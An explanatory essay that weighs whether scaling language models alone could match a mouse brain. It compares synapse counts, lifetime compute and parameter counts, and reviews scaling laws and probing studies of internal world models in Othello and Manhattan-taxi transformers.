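# Could scaling language models alone match a mouse brain? The argument, and what multimodality and architecture add

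## What is the argument, and what would it take to match a mouse?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. Since about 2020, some researchers and writers have argued that these models already do part of what a small animal's brain does, and that a bigger network, more text and more computing power will supply the rest. Critics reply that a mouse sees, smells, moves, explores and learns in ways that no amount of text can teach, and that a machine will need senses, a body or a different design to do the same.

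The mouse is a convenient benchmark because neuroscientists have studied mice and rats closely, and because some people expect human-level AI to follow soon after a machine with a mouse's abilities. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2023) set "mouse-level capacities" as an engineering goal on the way to conscious machines. He had said "fish-level" in the lecture behind the essay, but switched partly because there is much more research on how mice think.

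### Language models and brains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It calculates the probabilities with a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection multiplies the signal it carries by a number. These numbers are the model's parameters, and they start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in many passages of real text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction better. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained this way on internet text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used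 in training.

Most language models use the transformer, an architecture, or fixed network design, that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each token, a transformer calculates how much each earlier token matters and combines information from them accordingly. One by-product is in-context learning, in which a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

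After training a model to predict text, developers usually move on to post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for success. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the usual set-up, in which the model attempts a coding or mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and the parameters change according to the result. Developers then freeze the parameters, so anything a user later tells the model changes only the prompt.

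A brain is a network too. Its units are neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another through connections called synapses. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, which is why people compare a synapse with a parameter. The comparison is loose, since a mouse's synapses keep changing throughout its life.

### The argument in four premises

No single text sets out the whole argument. Forum posts, essays and research papers each state a piece of it, and the pieces fit together like this:

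1. A brain's abilities come from a network that learns.
2. A language model is also a network that learns, and it already has part of those abilities.
3. A language model's abilities grow predictably with scale.
4. Nothing a mouse does lies outside that growth.

If all four hold, a large enough language model will match a mouse.

Jacob Cannell argued at length for premise 1 in a 2015 forum post, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He proposed that a brain starts life with learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small library of simple inborn circuits, and that it learns every significant mental skill from there. Part of his evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes into the region that normally handles sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex and worked as visual cortex,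 though less well than normal visual cortex does. If one patch of cortex can take over another's job, much of the skill must come from learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, extended the argument to machines in a 2025 speech, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. He said the brain is a biological computer and asked why a digital one should not do the same things.

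Premise 1 conflicts with the older view that evolution built many special-purpose programs into the brain. A commenter on Cannell's post pointed to mammals whose newborns manage complex behaviour before they have had time to learn it. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, former DeepMind researcher Adam Marblestone describes a compromise that he takes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem (mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) that determines what the learning subsystem is rewarded for. Marblestone cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is roughly where we would expect the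 complexity to be if Byrnes is right.

This weakens premise 1 but does not refute it. A defender can say that training on human text substitutes for both evolution and a lifetime of experience. But text at best describes the signals that make a mouse seek company or flee a predator. Because text does not supply those signals, the defender still has to explain what would.

The evidence for premise 2 begins with GPT-3. In a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen stressed that GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. Animals also pick up tasks from a little experience, and nobody had designed this ability into GPT-3. A blog post, *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), supports the premise with anatomy, comparing language models with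 only the language areas of the human cortex. This gives premise 2 only limited support, because the premise requires an overlap with what a mouse does, and a mouse has no language.

The standard objection is that language models lack grounding, a link through perception or action between a system's symbols and the things they refer to. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) argued that language models therefore struggle with causal reasoning and physical common sense. Their paper predates ChatGPT, and models have since become much better at talking about cause and effect. Chalmers is also less worried in principle, because the text comes from people who did perceive the world. He cites work in which training on text sometimes produced internal maps of colour and space with the same structure as those from sensory training.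 The title of *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) states a middle position, that a system needs the link but not a body.

Premise 3 has some mathematics behind it. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data or its training compute. In the version that Branwen's essay applies to GPT-3, the error L falls with compute C as

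L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C counts petaflop/s-days, each one a day's work at 10^15 operations per second. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives L ≈ 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would give about 1.24, a fall of 28%. So progress is steady and each further step costs far more than the last.

It is less clear what L implies about skills. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, complained in Fortune (2025) that the measures that scale are not the ones that matter. Branwen, who disagrees with Marcus about scaling, concedes part of this, writing that he does not know what a scaled-up model would learn, or of anyone who does. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) compares different sizes of a family of models for robots and reports that embodied skills, unlike scores on standard image-and-text tests, did not improve uniformly with size. On tasks that require pointing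 to the right place in a scene, a bigger model without explicit training on coordinates could become more confident and less accurate. The paper suggests that the bigger model's stronger expectations from language may override a weak visual signal.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. The closest statement of it is what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have a design that scales, ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as "the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". Applied to text, the idea is that human writing relies throughout on logic, causality and object permanence, so a good enough predictor has to learn them. This may well be true of object permanence, but it is much less convincing for things people seldom write down, such as how a mouse shifts its weight on a thin stalk.

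Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, rejects premise 4, and a June 2026 update to the post adds a comparison with chess. Chess engines keep getting stronger with no sign of a plateau, but on an exam made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, they would stay at 50%. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others. Byrnes can therefore accept premise 3 and still deny the conclusion. He does not defend this objection in the post, partly because he thinks the details could hasten dangerous AI.

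### Four claims that people run together

People who argue about "scaling" often slide between four claims, which differ in what they allow a developer to change.

| Claim | Training | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only: a bigger text transformer suffices | Text prediction | Transformer |
| Other-data: a transformer suffices if it learns from more than text | Images, sound, video, movement or rewards as well | Transformer |
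| Other-design: a language model suffices if its network changes | Text prediction | Something else, for instance with lasting memory |
| None of these suffices | A different way of learning | A different kind of system |

The case for scale alone is the text-only claim, which fewer people defend than the arguments suggest. In a classic essay arguing for scaling, Branwen calls internet text "a single impoverished modality" and makes the other-data claim instead. The future system Branwen imagines is a transformer a hundred times larger, trained on video, photographs and robotics data as well as text, and placed inside an agent that plans and learns by reinforcement. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) treats the same route as one option, on the grounds that a robot told to pass a fragile cup carefully may need to know more about the physical world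 than it can learn from language.

Chalmers offers some support for the other-design claim. Transformers lack internal states that persist over time, but he points out that older language models had feedback loops and that some newer ones have external memory. Byrnes belongs in the last row because he expects powerful AI to learn continually, as a brain does, under a hardwired steering system. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, roughly fits there too, since his preferred systems predict a compressed summary of a scene instead of the next word or pixel.

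The distinction matters for reading evidence. A maze that defeats a text-only model counts against the text-only claim and leaves the other three standing.

### Why current products are a poor test of scale alone

A clean test would be to train transformers of increasing size on text prediction alone and see which mouse abilities appear. The original GPT-3 is close to what this test needs, but the leading products of 2026 differ from it in much more than size. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Its developers also used reinforcement learning to train it for coding, agentic work and reasoning over images, and they chose a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on any one token. If K3 can do something that GPT-3 could not, its size may therefore not be the reason.

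The same problem arises in the experiment most relevant to mice. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gave language models text versions of nine laboratory tasks for rodents. Within one family of openly available models, scores stopped rising at 7 billion parameters, while the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored much higher. Bugaud attributes the difference more to post-training than to parameter count. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the companies do not publish these models' sizes or full training recipes. Even the open family was trained on images as well as text.

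Failures are more informative than successes here. If a model with images and reinforcement learning added still cannot do something, a text-only model of the same size probably cannot either. This inference is not certain, because additions sometimes hurt performance. In one small comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, Bugaud found that the version with a vision component scored 32.6% on the text tasks, while the version without it scored 43.0%.

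### What a mouse does

A mouse is active mostly at night and finds its way by whisker touch, by smell and by keeping track of its own movements. It returns to places where it has found food, and when foraging it weighs the chance of a meal against the risk of being eaten. Its superior colliculus, a largely inborn visual centre, detects motion and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Mice also climb, dig, handle seeds with their forepaws, build nests, and feed and retrieve their pups.

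Mice have brain circuits dedicated to social behavior. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit there that controls mating by combining the animal's internal state with social contact.

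Mice learn fast. In the Morris water maze, where the animal swims around a pool until it finds a hidden platform, rodents typically reach their best performance within five sessions.

In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that training on images, text and video gives a robot useful knowledge but still not reliable control of its movements. It also concludes that general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may help plan a task and work out what went wrong, but that their use for low-level control is unproven.

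### What would count as a match

Having as many parameters as a mouse has synapses is the easiest standard to state, but meeting it proves the least. A network of that size does nothing useful before training, and what it can do afterwards depends on what it was trained to do.

If matching a mouse means equal test scores, AI has arguably done it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, averaged 86.7% on Bugaud's nine tasks, against a rodent reference of 78.9%. However, the model read a map of typed characters and chose among four moves. No mouse took the same test, so Bugaud derived the rodent figure from published learning curves. He calls the animal numbers approximate reference points, not competitive baselines.

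Matching a mouse's behaviour in the wild would require far more, because the machine would have to feed itself, stay alive and raise young in a place nobody had prepared for it. Zador and colleagues' embodied Turing test comes close to this standard but allows a simulated body. An artificial animal passes the test when its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's.

A machine could do everything a mouse does and still work differently inside, so matching a mouse's internal workings is a separate standard. *Lost in Translation* (2024) argues for studying the processes between inputs and outputs by intervening inside a model to see what causes what. *OmniMouse* presents models that predict activity in the mouse's visual cortex. They kept improving with more recordings, while the gains from making them larger levelled off. Neuroscientists have good reason to care about matching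 internal workings, but behaviour is what matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

A workable definition requires more than a test score but less than survival in the wild. A system is mouse-level if it can do what a mouse does, as well as a mouse does it, on a stated set of tasks. The choice of tasks matters a lot, since nine text versions of maze and lever tasks will give a different result from a list that includes retrieving pups in the dark. The list must also specify learning speed, because a robot that needs a million practice runs to forage as well as a mouse has matched the mouse's foraging but not how quickly the mouse learned it.

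## How does a mouse brain compare in size with a language model?

A mouse brain contains about 70 million neurons. In *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues (2018) credit the agreement on this total to a method that turns the whole brain into an even mixture and counts the neuronal nuclei in it. Counts for single regions are much less reliable. When two studies counted the cells in the same region, their results typically differed by a factor of 1.8, and in some regions by a factor of as much as 13.

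Nobody has counted all of a mouse's synapses, so people usually multiply the neurons by an average. A common choice is 7,000 synapses per neuron, which comes from estimates for the human brain:

70 million × 7,000 = 4.9 × 10^11, or about half a trillion.

The number of synapses per neuron varies widely around that average of 7,000. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Erö and colleagues estimate that it has 39 million neurons, while Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate about 52 million in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Most of these are tiny granule cells that receive only a handful of synapses each, so 7,000 is far too high for them. It is too low for the neocortex, a sheet of tissue that is folded in humans but smooth in mice. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome*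 multiplies a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by the neocortex's volume and gets 88.7 billion synapses. The neocortex has about 8.6 million neurons, so that is about 10,000 synapses each.

Synapse density is uncertain too. In *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) made glowing versions of two proteins found at excitatory synapses, counted the bright spots, and used an electron microscope to work out how many synapses a given number of spots represents. They estimated a minimum of 1.4 to 1.9 synapses per cubic micrometre in one part of the cortex, at least twice the figure above, but only 0.5 to 0.6 in the cerebellum.

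The number of synapses can also be estimated from brain volume, without using the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software found 523 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A whole mouse brain takes up 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, so at that density it would have about 230 billion synapses. The estimate of half a trillion may therefore be off by a factor of two or three, which is tolerable here because language models differ in size by much more than that.

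| Network | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|
| Mouse brain, at 7,000 synapses per neuron | 490 billion |
| Mouse brain, at the density of the mapped cubic millimetre | about 230 billion |
| Mouse neocortex alone | about 89 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2,800 billion |

If a parameter is equivalent to a synapse, developers have built networks at least as big as a mouse brain. By this count, GPT-3 was already a third to three-quarters the size of one, and Kimi K3 is six to twelve times the size.

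Critics can therefore no longer say that the models are too small. If Kimi K3 cannot do something a mouse can, defenders of scale alone will also find it hard to blame a shortage of parameters. They would have to argue that a synapse is worth many parameters, or that the model needs more text or more training.

### Measuring models in bees

People on AI forums half-jokingly measure language models in "bees", with one bee equal to one billion parameters. That makes GPT-3 "GPT-175bee", about the size of a hedgehog's or quail's brain.

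The unit is based on the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that deal with smell and memory. A honeybee has about 170,000 neurons there, or 140,000 after a correction for overcounting. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure taken from humans, that makes about a billion synapses. The estimate treats the mushroom bodies as the insect's version of a cortex. It also assumes that a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, on the grounds that a synapse's strength stores about five bits of information and developers can compress a parameter to eight or even four bits with little loss.

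The comparison depends heavily on which part of the mouse brain is counted. The whole brain comes to 490 bees, nearly three times the size of GPT-3. But the bee unit leaves out most of the bee's brain, so the fairer comparison is probably with the mouse's neocortex alone, which comes to 89 bees, about half the size of GPT-3.

### Adding up a lifetime of computation

Parameter counts leave out training. Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain is a universal learning machine, later proposed a rule that includes it:

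P = C × T

A network's total training compute, P, is the number of operations it performs in one cycle, C, multiplied by the number of cycles it trains for, T. Cannell claims that among networks with flexible, efficient designs, capability rises with P, whether the network is a brain or a program.

For a brain, we can treat each signal crossing a synapse as one operation. Suppose that a mouse lives for two years, or 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, and that each synapse passes one signal per second. Then

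P ≈ 4.9 × 10^11 × 6.3 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^19 operations.

GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, ten thousand times as many.

One signal per second is only a round number. Zanichelli and colleagues report that energy budgets for the rodent cortex use an average of four per second, based on recordings from rats in which individual neurons ranged from 0.15 to 16. They give typical rates in mice as anywhere from below 0.001 to 50 or more.

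| Signals per synapse per second | Operations in a two-year life | GPT-3's training compared with the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 × 10^18 | 68,000 times as much |
| 1 | 3 × 10^19 | 10,000 times as much |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2,500 times as much |
| 50 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 200 times as much |

No realistic firing rate closes the gap, and a third year of life would add only half as much again.

Cannell's list of animals and programs has no mouse, but the mouse figure of 3 × 10^19 falls between his figures for a lizard (10^19) and a cat (2 × 10^21). GPT-3 ranks above a raven (2 × 10^22) and a little below the language areas of the human brain (10^24). If the rule fully explained capability, GPT-3 would have surpassed mice in 2020.

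But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays only Go, used 5 × 10^20 operations, which is also more than a mouse uses in its life, even at four signals a second. Cannell treats P as a limit on what a system can do, and does not conclude that AlphaGo is cleverer than a mouse. He says that generality takes extra compute, and accepts that progress may need new algorithms as well as more compute. With those qualifications the rule is sensible, but it gives little support to the idea that scale alone is enough. A high P means that a program had enough compute to learn what a mouse knows, if its developers trained it on the right things.

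The rule is also hard to test, because somebody has to rank the animals and programs by intelligence. Cannell placed VPT, an OpenAI program that learned to play Minecraft from human videos and then from rewards, somewhere between a cat and a raven. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI disagreed, suspecting that VPT had mostly memorised common human strategies. Another reader pointed out that a patient trainer can teach a cat to respond to commands, and wondered what it would mean to teach VPT a trick. Cannell replied that a cat could probably never learn the long chain of steps that leads to a diamond tool. All of these points may be true, but a cat and VPT have so few abilities in common that there is no obvious way to say which is more intelligent.

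### Animals as a check on a forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used animals more cautiously. Her 2020 "biological anchors" report tried to forecast when AI would transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She started with the computing power of a human brain and estimated the size of a comparable model. She then used scaling laws to work out how much training such a model would need, and multiplied this by a "horizon length", meaning how much experience the model must go through before it gets feedback on its performance. The result was around 10^30, 10^33 or 10^36 operations, depending on the horizon. Her central estimate for when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware and better algorithms, was around 2050.

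She used small animals as a rough check on her estimate of the compute requirement. The models of the day should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly if the true figure were ten billion times higher, and as capable as primates or large birds if it were ten billion times lower. Neither seemed right to her, so she thought it fairly unlikely that her estimate was off by several orders of magnitude.

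This check can only catch enormous mistakes. An allowance of ten billion in each direction covers everything from flies to monkeys, so we can't use it to tell whether the models of 2020 were close to a mouse. The check also takes her assumptions about scaling as given and tests only whether the required model could be much larger or smaller.

Cannell thought the method still failed. He argued that it would have put the models of 2022 far behind primates in vision, when in his view they had roughly caught up. A defender of Cotra's approach found the vision example strong but did not accept that AI in general was already as impressive as a bee or a raven.

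Cotra's dates now look much too late. According to a 2026 review, the error came from one input, the speed at which algorithms improve, and most of the others were about right. She had relied on the only study then available, and its figure was so low that rounding it up instead of down would not have corrected the forecast. A critic of the review was unconvinced, because when Cotra later revised her dates, she listed about five changes, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. The critic suspected that a wish to sound reasonable had influenced the original date, but admitted that this is very hard to disprove.

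If the review is right, the animal check could not have helped, because it compared models with animals at one moment and the mistake was about how quickly the models would improve afterwards.

### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

A synapse and a parameter store similar amounts of information, about five bits for a synapse and four to eight for a parameter. But a synapse can change both quickly for a short time and slowly for a long time, so it may hold a temporary value as well as a lasting one. Synapses are also noisy. Some people argue, though it isn't settled, that transformers get ten or a hundred times more out of each parameter than a brain gets out of each synapse, because developers train them for so long.

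A neuron is also more complicated than a unit in a language model. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function. A neuron can adjust its own threshold, and its branches may multiply some inputs together or let one input block another. Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who compared language models with the brain's language areas in a 2022 blog post, thinks the adjustable thresholds hardly matter, because even five extra adjustable numbers per neuron would be trivial beside its thousands of synapses. He is much less sure about the branches.

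At four signals a second, this complexity would have to make each signal worth about 2,500 ordinary operations for a mouse's lifetime computation to match GPT-3's training. That seems like a lot for one synapse. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs, so nobody can rule this out.

Firing rates also affect how a brain compares with a model in use. A synapse is inactive most of the time, whereas GPT-3 uses every parameter for every token, at about two operations each. If each synapse carries four signals a second, a mouse brain performs about 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second. GPT-3 performs the same number to produce about six tokens, a short phrase. Kimi K3 is more like a brain in this respect because its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it does less computation than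 its parameter count suggests.

Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in a mouse's olfactory bulb, the first stage in processing smell, at 7.2 million, almost as many as in the entire neocortex. Millidge writes that a mouse also devotes much of its cortex to smell, and little to sight or hearing. These areas and the cerebellum together hold most of a mouse's neurons, and they deal with smell and movement, which a text model never has to handle. Leaving those neurons out makes the mouse look smaller and the model look better, but it also ignores much of what a mouse does.

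This is why Millidge thinks we cannot directly compare counts until models perform all the tasks that animals do. For example, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper has 1.2 billion parameters and transcribes speech nearly as well as a person, while Millidge estimates that the human auditory cortex has between 700 billion and a trillion synapses. Either the brain processes sound very inefficiently, or it does far more with sound than transcribe speech. Until a model does everything the auditory cortex does, we cannot tell whether one parameter replaces one synapse or several hundred. The problem is worse for mice and language models, which have even less in common than Whisper and a human listener.

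### What wiring maps and simulations add

The mapped cubic millimetre comes from the MICrONS project. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then used electron microscopy to reconstruct more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses in the same tissue. These counts come from real tissue, but they cover less than a four-hundredth of the brain. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' signals.

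A wiring map is also incomplete. Electron microscopy shows which cells connect but reveals little about the chemicals and receptors that determine what a connection does, which is a bit like knowing which units of a language model are joined without knowing most of the numbers on the connections. Recordings of neural activity can fill in some of this information. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* presents a network that learned from the same mouse's responses to natural videos and can predict how that mouse's neurons respond to other kinds of images. But predicting activity in one part of the brain is still far from reproducing behavior such as deciding where to look for food.

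In November 2025, Japan's University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, built with the Allen Institute in Seattle and run on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's computing nodes and performed an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

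The simple counting method gives only about 10^11 operations per second for 26 billion synapses at four signals a second. Fugaku did about 70,000 times as much work because the model divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the voltage and the flow of ions in each. If a mouse brain has to be modelled in this much detail, its computing power is far higher than Cannell estimates.

Yet the simulation does not behave like a mouse, partly because it leaves out much of the brain. It has less than a third of the 88.7 billion synapses that the density estimate gives for the neocortex, and it lacks the cerebellum, brainstem and hypothalamus, which a mouse needs to move, eat and stay alive. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the model in a resting state, with no task to do.

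More synapses would not fix this by themselves. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a much earlier simulation on an IBM supercomputer that had eight million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, or about 50 billion synapses in all. That is nearly twice as many as in the Fugaku model, though with less detail. *CerebroSim* mentions a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. That simulation does not act like a person, even though it has as many neurons as a human brain.

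These models mostly lack the right connections with the right strengths. The Blue Brain Project, for example, built a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses before anyone had a detailed map to copy. Its software placed neurons in a virtual volume, joined them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density matched real tissue. The result had realistic statistics but not the wiring of any particular rat. Matching recorded activity does not solve the problem either, because very different settings can produce similar activity. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, and few have a body to move or an environment to learn from.

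A simulation with about a seventieth as many neurons as the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has done better. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, using a map of its real wiring. The simulated neurons were very simple and the fly had no body. The researchers switched on simulated taste cells, observed which other neurons responded, and compared the results with experiments on living flies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91% of its 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, right.

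## What does predicting text teach a model, and does more of it help?

If language models are already as big as a mouse brain, the case for scale alone depends on what they learn from text and whether more text and parameters would teach them the rest. Developers have a formula for how fast text prediction improves, but not for what else a model learns along the way, so researchers have had to look inside models to find out.

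### What ten times the computing power buys

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. It is the average, over the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

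N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^α is the extra error from a model being too small to represent every pattern in the language. B/D^β is the extra error from too little training text. A and B set how large these errors are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text, which means people's next words are partly unpredictable however good the predictor is.

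Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to the results of real training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit to data from the same experiments gives

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2085/D^0.3658

DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so training a model with either ten times Chinchilla's parameters or ten times its text would take ten times the compute.

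| Model | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1× | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 10× | 1.929 |
| Ten times the text | 10× | 1.931 |
| 3.2 times the parameters and the text | 10× | 1.921 |
| Ten times the parameters and the text | 100× | 1.886 |
| Unlimited parameters and text | unlimited | 1.817 |

Ten times the compute, divided evenly between model size and training text, lowers the loss by less than 3%, from 1.974 to 1.921. But most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can remove, and the extra compute removes about a third of the rest. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that if the loss per word falls by ΔL, the probability that the model gives to a text of n words rises by a factor of e^(nΔL). For a passage of 100 tokens, the drop above makes the actual text nearly 200 times as probable.

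The formula also shows why parameter count alone is a poor guide to performance. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and used the same compute, but was trained on a quarter as much text.

The formula is risky to use for models far larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the formula has no theoretical basis and often fits worse than standard machine-learning methods. The same paper finds that the fit gets much worse without E, which is missing from the older formula that Branwen applied to GPT-3. The formula also assumes that every training token is new, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes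 that good text is scarce enough that developers reuse it.

### Why lower loss need not mean a new skill

Even with a perfect formula for loss, we could not predict when a model will gain a particular ability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and rare subjects barely affect it. Suppose that one token in a million depends on knowing how a mouse keeps its balance on a thin stalk, and that a model improves from giving those tokens a 1% probability to giving them 50%. Its loss falls by 0.000004, less than a ten-thousandth of the reduction from using ten times the compute. The loss curve would look the same whether or not the model had learned this. Loss also doesn't measure the ability to balance, only how well the model predicts text about it.

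Predictions of how well a model will score are unreliable even for written tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls, and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists some of the other patterns: abilities that appear suddenly, get worse with scale, or get worse before they get better.

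*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a result that helps the case for scale. Models trained on the same data that reach the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. So loss does tell us something about what a model has learned from a given body of text. But the finding is about the tests researchers give to language models, so it is only weak support for conclusions about foraging.

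### The case that prediction builds a model of the world

Premise 2, that a language model already has part of a brain's abilities, rests on the idea that good prediction requires more than word statistics. If a character in a story walks two blocks north from the station, turns right and sees a building, a predictor with a map of the town is more likely to name the building correctly than one that has only statistics on which words tend to follow "sees". Training favors whatever lowers the loss, so it may produce a map if one helps.

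*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The researchers wrote out 20 million games of random legal moves as sequences of tokens and trained a small transformer to predict the next move. The training data contained no board and no rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

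They then tested whether the model's internal activity encoded the board by training a probe, a small separate network that takes this activity as input and classifies each square as black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, against about 26% for a probe of an untrained model. Next they altered the activity until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this information, not merely storing it.

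Later work has strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the board is easier to read with a probe that classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found support for the hypothesis in larger models such as Llama-2 and Qwen2.5.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found something similar to the Othello result in language models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and fitted a simple linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probe explained 88% of the variation in location for the model with 7 billion parameters and 91% for the one with 70 billion. For places within New York City, it explained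 only 22% and 36%. The larger model therefore improved more on the places where the probe's predictions were worse, as a defender of scale would hope.

However, a model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn where each country is. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training, the probe put that country's places in roughly the right direction but not the right spot. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space. A mouse's map also has to track where the mouse is now, which a list of coordinates for famous places doesn't do.

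### A map that fails at detours

The best-known counter-evidence is *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi trips into sequences of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One model, trained on the shortest routes between intersections, found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips.

Then the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. When they replaced 1% of turns, only about two-thirds of the routes remained valid, and when they replaced 10%, fewer than a tenth did. They also reconstructed street maps from the models' routes, and these contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A model trained on random walks did far better. With 75% of turns replaced at random, 74% of its routes were still valid.

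Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-wandering model had an accurate map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the model's internal activity at least nine times out of ten. The model made errors because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, which interfere with one another on long trips unlike those in its training. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the taxi's true position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

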